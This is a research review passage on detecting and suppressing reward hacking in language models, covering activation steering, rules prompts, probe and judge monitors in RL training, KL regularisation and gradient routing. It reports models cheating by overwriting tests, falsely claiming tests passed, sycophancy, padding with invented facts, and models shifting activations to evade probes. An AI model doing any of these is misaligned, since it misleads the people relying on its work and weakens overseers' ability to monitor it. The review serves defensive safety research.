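Each of Meek and colleagues' 103 transcripts covers one task, with long written reasoning and up to 120 turns. Of the 42 in which the model cheated successfully, they used 24 to build steering directions and 8 to choose settings such as the layer. They tested steering on the tasks from the other 10, plus 20 tasks on which the model had not cheated. They ran each test task twice, so every cheating rate comes from 60 runs. They also ran the original, solvable versions of the same 30 tasks to check whether steering made the model worse at programming.

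Another language model, GLM-5, labelled each roughly sentence-long passage as hacking or not. Its labels matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and both misses and false alarms lower the score. GLM-5 also marked "decline" passages, in which the agent rejects a cheat or accepts that the tests will fail.

### Three ways to find a direction

The first is the contrastive direction introduced earlier, which subtracts a direction for declining to cheat from one for cheating, after scaling both to length one:

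$$u \propto \hat v_{\text{hack}} - \hat v_{\text{decline}}$$

Both directions come from comparing the passages in question with the rest of the same transcript, which cancels out whatever is specific to one programming problem. The difference between them, $u$, still captures something besides cheating. The team built a separate direction for being close to the next action, using turns with no hacking or declining, and its cosine similarity with $u$ was −0.24. Steering against $u$ therefore makes the agent somewhat more inclined to wrap up and submit, as well as to reject cheating.

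The second direction comes from optimisation. The researchers froze the model and trained only a vector, using 108 passages in which the agent committed to a cheat. They paired each passage with six honest alternatives, such as "If this task is impossible, I should honestly submit." Training minimised

$$\sum_{\text{cheating}} \max(0,\, L^- - \lambda)^2 + \sum_{\text{honest}} \max(0,\, L^+ - \lambda)^2,$$

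where $L^-$ is large when the steered model finds the cheating sentence likely, and $L^+$ is large when it finds the honest one unlikely. Once the loss on a sentence falls below $\lambda$, that sentence stops affecting the vector. This prevents training from pushing a few sentences so hard that the model becomes incoherent.

The third is a "rules vector", meant to reproduce the effect of written rules. The team put a list of principles against cheating in the prompt and ran the model 146 times. In 141 runs, the model cited the principles at least once as a reason for its actions. The vector is the average activation on those citations minus the average on the rest of the reasoning.

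The researchers also looked up the words closest to each vector. The contrastive direction was closest to "trick" and "disguised", and the rules vector to "compliance" and "refuse". The optimised vectors were closest to a jumble of digits, brackets and unrelated words, even though one of them produced the best results.

### Where to set the cap

All the edits acted on the model's reasoning tokens at layer 35. Some runs added or subtracted a vector at every token, while others used capping with a threshold $\tau$.

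Meek and colleagues compared the average and the highest projection onto $u$ over the preceding tokens as predictors of whether the agent's next action would be a cheating edit. The highest projection predicted better, so cheating seems to follow brief spikes along $u$. They tried capping because it cuts off such spikes.

The researchers chose thresholds by plotting the projections of hacking, declining and ordinary reasoning and finding values that separated them. A cap at 0, which removes only the positive part of the projection, lowered cheating from 27% to 10%. Caps at −4 and −8 lowered it to 5% and 3%, and the model never cheated with caps at −12 and −16.

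Lower thresholds work better but are less selective. A capped projection is $\min(p, \tau)$, so if $\tau$ is below every token's normal projection, the cap sets all tokens to exactly $\tau$, including those unrelated to reward hacking. Lu and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their assistant direction. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, compared the harmful replies prevented with the benchmark points lost, and chose the 25th, which happened to be close to the average for the model's ordinary assistant replies.

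Meek and colleagues' results don't show that capping has fewer side effects than addition. Capping along $u$ left the model solving 72 to 77% of the original problems, and subtracting $u$ from every token left it solving 70 to 77%. Their argument that capping should have fewer side effects, because it makes smaller changes to fewer tokens, is still plausible.

### How far cheating fell

The table shows some of the settings tested. A run counts as an honest submission if the agent's last submission is a genuine attempt to meet the specification and the agent does not cheat afterwards.

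| Treatment | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap along $u$ at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap along $u$ at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Subtract $u$, strength 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Cap along optimised vector at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Add optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
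| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Add rules vector, strength 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

Sixteen of the 60 unsteered runs cheated, while two or fewer did with most of the steering settings. That drop is much too large to be chance. The table doesn't compare steering with a random vector of the same size, but steering is unlikely to have worked just by disrupting the model, because the effect was large and solve rates stayed steady.

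The differences among the successful methods are much less certain. A cheating rate of 2% is one run out of 60. The increase in solved problems from 75% to 82% is four runs, and it disappears at neighbouring strengths, where the same optimised vector gave 77% (strength 12) and 72% (strength 20). These results do not show that steering made the model a better programmer.

The optimised vector clearly scored higher than the rules prompt on only one measure, honest submissions, at 92% against 78%. That comparison is biased toward the vector, because the researchers trained it on sentences about submitting honestly. The rules told the agent to stop and report impossible tests while still delivering its best attempt, and an agent that did so without using the submit tool would not have counted as honest.

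### A second attempt with a higher price

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, used contrastive activation addition to compute a cheating direction and subtracted it from a coding model's activations. On 103 ImpossibleBench tasks, cheating fell from 7.8% to 1.0% when the steering covered both the prompt and the reply, and to 3.8% when it covered only the prompt. But legitimate solutions also fell by nearly half, from 23.3% to 13.5% when steering covered both and to 12.6% when it covered only the prompt.

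On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, steering on the prompt alone eliminated cheating, and the model solved 31.3% of problems. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50%. These percentages would fit a subset of only 16 tasks, in which case the 6.3% would be a single run.

The thesis concludes that the model largely commits to cheating while it reads the prompt. Consistent with this, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, which is mainly about an intervention during training, found that steering on the prompt gave a better combination of low cheating and high accuracy than steering on the response. Meek and colleagues steered only the model's generated reasoning, so they may have missed an effective place to intervene. However, they got their results by steering a single layer, whereas the thesis's method needed several at once.

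### Why written rules do almost as well

The thorough rules prompt in Meek and colleagues' study lists nine principles, names most of the common tricks, and tells the agent to report contradictory tests. It also instructs the agent to check its plan against the principles before writing any code and again after every failed test run. A prompt like this fits the benchmark closely, but so does the optimised vector.

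Much shorter prompts have also reduced cheating on impossible tests. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting version of the easier, single-file problems. GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with the loosest instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven newer models small Python tasks with one test that contradicted the specification. Five cheated in 65 to 100% of episodes, and the other two, both Claude models, never did. After they added one sentence to the prompt saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes.

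One sentence can have such a large effect because the original instructions conflict. Ozer and Nti's agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted only when all tests passed. Some of what the benchmark counts as cheating may be a model resolving that conflict in favour of the tests. The conflict can't excuse all of it, since the three cheating models in the main experiment recognised the contradiction in 95% of episodes but clearly told the user about it in only 27%.

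Prompts do less when the task is more realistic. On multi-file software problems, Zhong and colleagues' strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a way out worked better: when it could flag the task for a human and stop, cheating fell to 9%. (The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.)

Prompting failed most clearly in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which hid shortcuts in the data of three machine learning tasks. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up answers it was supposed to predict. Two of the tasks also had a real pattern to learn, so agents didn't need the shortcuts there. Seven agents took shortcuts in 60.2% of runs. A rule warning them against these specific kinds of leakage lowered the rate to 54.0%, and most of the improvement came from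 one model, GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

A good prompt leaves almost no cheating for steering to remove on impossible tests, so they are poorly suited to showing that steering is worth the effort. Shortcuts like those in BAITBENCH would be a better test of steering, but neither Meek and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues tried it on them.

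### Whether rules survive a long task

Meek and colleagues argue for steering mainly because written rules may become less effective over long tasks. One reason is that agents often compact their history, replacing older messages with a summary to save space, and the summary might leave out the rules.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, after compaction. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in context. After one compaction, they broke the rules 30% of the time because the summaries often left them out. In a follow-up with three models, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule had come from a user message, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the software preserved. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also brought violations to zero and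 added only about 47 tokens.

Meek and colleagues put their rules in the system message. The rules held cheating to 2% in runs of up to 120 turns, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't make the rules ineffective.

However, a single hack may matter more in a long task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer hidden in a file they could find. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so again in later games. In separate single-game tests, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them. If a prompt prevents most hacks but one still occurs, more could follow over a long session.

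In the appendix to their paper, Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that the agent should disregard any rule in the way. This undid most of the benefit of the rules, even though one of the rules was to treat such instructions as void.

That is a serious problem for a developer whose rules have to hold against users. But the experiment doesn't show that steering would do better, because the team didn't test a steered model with the same sentence. The sentence also changes what counts as cheating. A user who asks for passing tests by any means has arguably approved the trick, so a vector that blocked it would override an instruction rather than correct a misunderstanding.

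### Other tasks and dishonest characters

To see whether the vectors worked outside programming, Meek and colleagues used 400 prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of requests that state how the answer will be scored. The scoring is easy to exploit, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords or removing its substance to raise a readability score. The unsteered model exploited the scoring on 42% of the test prompts.

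The old settings didn't carry over, because activations on these prompts had a different distribution. The team set aside 91 prompts to choose new strengths and thresholds, and tested on the other 309. In the table, a "degenerate" answer is empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

| Treatment | Exploited the scoring | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Subtract $u$, strength 24 | 28% | 1% |
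| Add rules vector, strength 24 | 27% | 3% |
| Add original optimised vector, strength 20 | 23% | 11% |
| Add new optimised vector, strength 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Add new optimised vector, strength 28 | 6% | 11% |

Subtracting $u$ removed about a third of the exploitation, even at several times the strength that had nearly ended cheating on code. The new optimised vector did much better. The researchers had retrained it on the same coding passages, but with shorter honest alternatives that didn't mention submitting, since these prompts have nothing to submit. Its success shows that examples of cheating on code can help reduce exploitation on other tasks, but the researchers still had to adapt the vector and find the right strength.

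An agent that moves between coding and writing might therefore need different settings for each, and a way to tell which to use. The published comparison on these prompts didn't test written rules, so it can't show whether steering worked better than they would have. GLM-5 judged all of these answers, using an example of a cheating answer and an honest one for each prompt.

The team also tested whether the direction is related to honesty in general. They steered the model along $u$ while it wrote short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, such as whether a father saw his daughter's scene in the school play. Without steering, the characters lied in 33% of 120 stories. Steering strongly towards hacking raised this to 56%, while steering equally strongly away lowered it only to 27%, which could be chance. In the job interview stories, characters lied more often when the model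 was steered away from hacking (18 of 20 stories) than without steering (14 of 20). Lying in fiction is also weak evidence about the model's own honesty, because a good story may need a character who lies.

### What a capability test can miss

Steering with a different direction had a side effect that Meek and colleagues' measures might have missed. *Breaking Bad* built its "task badness" direction from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or merging code, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. On one impossible task where Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of this direction lowered the rate to 39%. A random vector had no effect, and a direction for desperation, an emotion that Anthropic had linked to cheating in Claude, lowered the rate to 64%.

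The moderate dose seemed to work by keeping the agent trying. It still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts. At double this dose the cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent falsely reported passing tests, as mentioned earlier. It still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, so checking only solvable problems would not have revealed this, because an agent that always concludes it has passed is usually right on those problems.

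Meek and colleagues' main check on capability also used solvable problems. They label submissions as honest based on the submitted code, not on whether the agent describes the test results truthfully. The two directions may also overlap, since steering against $u$ pushes the model towards words such as "confirm" and "correct", while subtracting task badness pushes it towards "confirm" and "no problem". The models are different and neither paper compares the two directions, so this is only a reason to check. Counting how often a steered agent reports failed tests as failed would settle it.

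*Breaking Bad* also reports mixed results in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on programming problems that could be solved honestly, where cheating meant calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. In Gemma-4-31B, the same subtraction lowered cheating on an impossible task from 42% to 20%. It had no effect on a business task in which Gemma copied a competitor's work, possibly because the instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the competitor's file.

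## Using internal signals to stop reward hacking during reinforcement learning

Steering a trained coding agent leaves the tendency to cheat in its weights. Some researchers have instead used internal signals during reinforcement learning, while the model is still learning to cheat. The two most detailed studies examined flaws that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters learned in a test environment.

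### How GRPO reinforces a cheat

Both studies used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm for tasks that software can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. If answer $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the larger the change.

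In both studies, code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. Each group had 16 answers, but four are enough to show the effect. In an example group of four, one answer is correct, one is wrong but replaces the tests with fake ones that always pass, and two fail without tampering with the tests.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the cheat loses 3 | Advantage if the cheat is left out |
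|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Cheat | 3.5 | +1 | −0.58 | none |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Without a fix, the cheat gets the same advantage as the correct answer. A penalty of 3 cancels the cheat's reward from the tests, so training discourages it as much as an honest failure. Screening leaves the cheat out of the group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

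On a harder problem, all the honest answers might fail. The cheat would then be the only answer with a positive advantage (+1.73), and training would reinforce it more strongly than before.

Penalties and screening both need a monitor that detects cheating. It can be a second language model that reads the answers, or a probe or direction applied to the activations. A bad monitor can make matters worse. If it misses the cheat in this example and penalises the correct answer instead, the cheat gets +1.73.

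### Why models come back to cheating

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the latest version of their study, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems. The models had permission to overwrite the test function, and their cheating went through three phases:

1. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed anyway, because they wrote real checks that their own code couldn't pass. In one example, Phi-4-mini wrote a test that wrongly expected "abc" and "abdc" to be more than one edit apart, and its program failed that test.
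2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, but seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now the new function only printed a message such as "All tests passed." Cheating then dominated the rest of the training.

The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model with different random seeds. The models may not have been trying to cheat in the first phase, which Wu and Tang call failed hacking. Programmers often write tests alongside a solution, and a model that was trying to cheat had no reason to include tests it might fail. The tests in the third phase checked nothing, so they are much stronger evidence of cheating.

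The models seem to have returned to cheating because solving problems honestly earned so little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini never entered the third phase, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner.

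### A penalty for "shortcut" activations

Wu and Tang based their monitor on 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than programming. In one pair, a worker who is scored on the number of support tickets closed either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which correctly separated the sentences in the other 20 pairs.

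They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being tested. These also scored perfectly on their held-out pairs, but only the shortcut direction consistently tracked the rise in cheating during training. Good results on purpose-written sentences are therefore weak evidence that a direction will detect cheating.

To turn the direction into a penalty, they computed each answer's projection $s_i$ and compared it with the rest of the group:

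$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's projections. Only answers with an above-average projection lose reward. The team tried an additive and a multiplicative penalty, and computed the advantages afterwards:

$$R_i' = R_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_i' = R_i\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\, S(z_i)\bigr)\ \text{ if } z_i > 0,$$

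where $\alpha$ is the strength and $S$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ towards 1.

At Wu and Tang's chosen strength of $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative version is much harsher than the discount they describe. $S(z)$ is above 0.5 for any positive $z$, so the factor $1 - 2S(z)$ is negative, and every answer with an above-average projection gets a negative reward. A successful cheat with $z = 1$ drops from 3.5 to −1.62. At $\alpha = 1$ it would drop only to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The additive penalty at $\alpha = 2$ would reduce it to 1.5.

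This arithmetic probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative version cut Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, and why the additive version did worse. However, the reward for a correct answer with $z = 0.1$ drops from 3.5 to −0.17, below the reward for an honest failure. This hardly seemed to matter in practice. When the researchers trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole, it solved 15.0% of problems with this penalty and 15.2% without it.

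Another weakness is that the method compares answers only within a group. If all 16 answers cheat, those with below-average projections onto the shortcut direction keep their full reward. Training then favours cheats with smaller projections rather than honest answers.

It is also unclear which activation Wu and Tang scored. Their description of the method specifies the last token of the prompt, but the model processes text from left to right, so the answer cannot affect that activation. Since all 16 answers in a group share the same prompt, their projections would be identical, every $z_i$ would be zero, and there would be no penalty. Elsewhere, Wu and Tang describe projecting each answer's own activations. They presumably did so here too, since the penalty had a large effect, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which tokens to use.

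The table shows how often the trained models cheated when they could overwrite the tests, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini cheated | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama cheated | Llama solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no fix | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive shortcut penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
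| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Suppression during generation capped the projection onto the shortcut direction at zero while the model wrote its training answers. This worked poorly. Wu and Tang suggest that training could still change the weights to get around the blocked direction.

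The multiplicative penalty did better than the judge on every measure. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which an internal signal beat a method that uses only the output. But the differences in cheating are 7 to 9 percentage points, and the results have no margins of error. The team also chose $\alpha$ using Phi-4-mini's results. The penalty lowered cheating by a similar amount in Qwen3-4B (from 79.0% to 18.1%) and Qwen3-8B (from 75.2% to 16.0%), but the researchers didn't test the judge on those models. Even the best penalty left far more cheating than closing the loophole did.

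### A probe as the monitor

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a loophole that a developer could more easily create by accident. The prompt mentions that a function called "run_tests" will check the solution. Nobody tells the model that if its code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real one.

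The team first used this environment in December 2025 to train Qwen3-4B with its written reasoning switched off. Beforehand, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without a fix, it cheated in 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers could check every answer against the real tests, so they had true labels for cheating. A penalty based on these labels kept cheating near 0%. They then flipped 10% of the labels at random to imitate a monitor with 90% accuracy, and models trained with the flipped labels cheated 15% of the time on average. A probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet a penalty based on it kept cheating at 0%.

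The size of the penalty helps to explain why the more accurate monitor failed. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of cheats and the penalty is $P$, successful cheating earns on average

$$3.5 - (1 - m)\,P.$$

The team set the penalty at $P = 3$. With $m = 0.1$, cheating earned 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Removing that incentive would have required a penalty above $3/(1 - m)$, or about 3.33.

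The probe's overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how many cheats it missed, because false alarms lower accuracy too. A probe with many false alarms but hardly any missed cheats could be only 80% accurate and still work well. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating.

The difference between 0% and 15% is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method had only three training runs, and the 15% comes from a single run in which cheating rose sharply. The probe also had a large advantage because the team trained it on examples of this kind of cheating, written by models that had already learned it. A developer facing an unknown loophole would have no such examples.

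The other methods did worse:

- An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate during training but caught roughly 85 to 95% of cheats. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, at a considerable cost to programming ability.
- Screening was less reliable than penalties. Two of the three runs that used the judge for screening learned to cheat, as did one of the three that used the probe.
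- Inoculation prompting gave inconsistent results. Some models rarely cheated after the researchers removed the prompt, while others cheated almost all the time. The most protective prompt did the most damage to programming ability.

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar cost. In their arithmetic task, penalties and inoculation prompting both brought Qwen2.5-7B's cheating below 20%, but only the penalties let its real performance keep improving. (Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training for a different purpose, to stop reward hacking from spreading into other bad behaviour.)

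### Ten runs instead of three

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the first follow-up paper, still reported good results. Models trained with its best methods performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. The full study of November 2026 was a harder test, in which Wong and colleagues doubled the training to 400 steps and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. They also trained the main probe on examples of deception unrelated to programming, which are closer to the data a developer would have before discovering a loophole.

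With a simple penalty based on this probe, models still learned to cheat in most runs, and they finished slightly worse at programming than they had started. A penalty from an AI judge also failed to prevent cheating in most runs. Neither worked better than penalties from simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy, which were made by flipping true labels at random.

A monitor's random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. But models can learn to evade a monitor they are trained against, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

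The unrelated probe was also weak from the start. On stored answers from this environment, it detected 51% of cheats, while a probe trained on cheats from that environment detected 92%. The team built the second probe from the first three unmonitored runs, then used it as a penalty. When they repeated those three runs with the same seeds, none learned to cheat. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs the models' activations shifted, so the probe gave the same text lower scores.

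Such a shift can go unnoticed. In one run with a very sensitive version of the unrelated probe, the model never took up cheating, so the repair seemed to have worked. But by the end of the run, the probe caught only 48% of a stored set of cheats, down from 89%, so it would have been much less likely to catch the model exploiting a loophole it discovered later.

Screening prevented this shift in activations, although some runs still learned cheats that the unrelated probe had never detected. Screening can also fail with a perfect monitor. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every cheat, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. They counted only wrong answers as cheating, so correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the group. Those answers earned full reward, and training on them taught the model to replace tests.

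Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but they could outweigh the reward for solving the problem. In one set of runs, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. Four of the ten models ended up submitting worthless code, such as a program that just printed "Hello, world!", which the probe hardly penalised.

Training on easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, which the model could initially solve 20% of the time, but only six did on an easier set, which it could initially solve 49% of the time. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps made little difference. The reduction on easier problems agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that models return to cheating when correct answers are too rare.

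### Sycophancy in a medical chat

Wong and colleagues also built an environment that rewards sycophancy. Qwen3-4B answers real patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggests a diagnosis or belief. Half of these suggestions are wrong, including one that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with a doctor's reply, 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, and 0 otherwise.

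The correct answer always receives the highest reward, but agreeing with the user is an easy way to get a good one. A model that always agreed would average 0.75, because it would receive 1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The standard training set contained hard questions that the model initially answered correctly only about a quarter of the time. During training, the model became more sycophantic and used phrases like "You're absolutely right" more often, even though the reward didn't depend on such wording.

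A simple penalty from a sycophancy probe had no effect. The team then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used screening instead of a penalty. Together, these changes cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The model's medical performance fell by only 1.2 points.

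This is a much larger improvement than most attempts to steer released models away from sycophancy have achieved. But the probe was poor. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic ones, so screening must have discarded many good answers. The easier questions also account for part of the gain.

An AI judge that didn't use the model's internal signals did equally well. With a lower threshold, a more capable judge and easier questions, sycophancy fell by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

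In a third environment, the model wrote short biographies and earned too much reward for detail, so it learned to pad them with invented facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 points, and the improved probe by about 9. The probe had caught 68% of such biographies in tests, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the behavior developed during training.

On these results, a probe is not more reliable than a large judge, but it takes less compute to run, which could still make it worthwhile for a developer training on millions of answers. Wong and colleagues warn that better monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the environment. They tested only one small model, without written reasoning, on loopholes they already knew about.

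### Keeping the prompt's representation fixed

All of these penalties and screens need a monitor that can recognise cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that doesn't, called prompt KL regularisation. As a language model processes a prompt, it predicts each next token, although nobody uses those predictions. The method adds a penalty when reinforcement learning changes them:

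$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{prompt}} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the prediction of the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a fixed reference copy, both given the preceding tokens $x_{<t}$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The penalty doesn't cover the answer, so the model can still learn new ways to solve the task.

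On three tasks of different sizes, this method held the cheating rate below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The researchers did not have to change the reward or close the loophole.

Two experiments support the idea that a model's representation of the task strongly influences whether it cheats. In the steering comparison described earlier, steering on the prompt worked better than steering on the response. In the second experiment, the researchers swapped prompt activations between models, which could either transfer cheating to a model or reduce it. If cheating depends this heavily on how the model represents the task, a developer might be able to prevent several kinds of cheating without a separate monitor for each.

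The method constrains activations only indirectly, so training could still change parts of the prompt's activations that hardly affect next-token predictions but that the model later uses to write its answer. Coding agents may also discover a loophole halfway through a task, in a file or error message that comes after the text the penalty covers.

Developers already apply KL penalties to a model's answers to stop it from drifting too far from its starting point. Wu and Tang used a weak penalty, as did Wong and colleagues, and their models still learned to cheat. A stronger penalty can also prevent useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already suppressing cheating, and a strong KL penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Applying the penalty only to the prompt should interfere less with learning to solve problems.

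### Learning the cheat in removable weights

Researchers can also use gradients, the changes to each weight that training calculates from an answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes using gradients to detect cheating and filter it out of the training data. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted gradients to directions taken from clean training, which delayed cheating on mathematical problems.

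Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour but controls which weights learn it. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Alex Turner, who supervised the original work, gives the example of confining a model's knowledge of trees to a few dimensions of one layer. Whenever the model trains on words such as "tree" or "forest", the method sets the gradients for the layer's other dimensions to zero.

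*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT. The researchers add a "forget" adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model. When a monitor flags an answer, the answer keeps its full reward, but they zero the gradients for all the other weights so that only the adapter learns from it. After training, they remove the adapter, which should also remove the cheating.

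The GRAFT researchers found that ordinary penalties stopped the cheats their monitor detected, but the model still learned the ones the monitor missed. Routing could help with these too. Once the adapter produces a certain kind of cheating, training may put less pressure on the other weights to learn it, even on answers the monitor fails to flag.

Leaving the reward unchanged also removes the direct incentive to avoid detection, because flagged and unflagged answers receive the same reward. The method still depends on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor flags too many honest answers, the adapter will learn some of the useful skills, and the model will lose them when the researchers remove the adapter.

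## Diagnoses inside frontier production models

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on small open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic can apply the same tools to their own, much larger models, but they have mainly published diagnoses. They look for internal patterns that accompany a bad behaviour, then steer the model to check whether those patterns affect the behaviour. A shipped repair would keep an edit like this active in the version that customers use.

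### Latent attribution

Wang and colleagues found the toxic-persona feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. A developer with a faulty production model may have no similar model without the flaw to compare it with. Even if there is one, the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method from OpenAI that avoids both problems. ("Latent" is another name for an SAE feature.)

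The method starts with a prompt that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and takes one answer of each kind. It then estimates, for each feature, how much less probable the bad answer would become if that feature went back to its average level while the model read the prompt. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have about two million. The researchers therefore approximate it:

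$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to $a_t$. A lower loss means a more probable answer, so $\delta_{i,t}$ is positive when the feature made the answer more probable.

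The researchers average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good answer's value from the bad answer's, and average the result over many pairs. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. For one pair, the difference at one token is

$$-\bigl((g_t^{\text{bad}} - g_t^{\text{good}})\cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

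A feature scores highly only if it is both unusually active on the prompt and pushes the model toward the bad answer over the good one. The table shows this with invented numbers; "slope" means $g_t \cdot d_i$.

| Feature | Activity above average | Slope for the bad answer | Slope for the good answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active and favours the bad answer | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Active but affects neither answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
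| Influential but no more active than usual | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If the second feature had become that active during fine-tuning, model diffing might have ranked it first. A search using only gradients would have picked the third, which could strongly steer the model but did not affect this answer.

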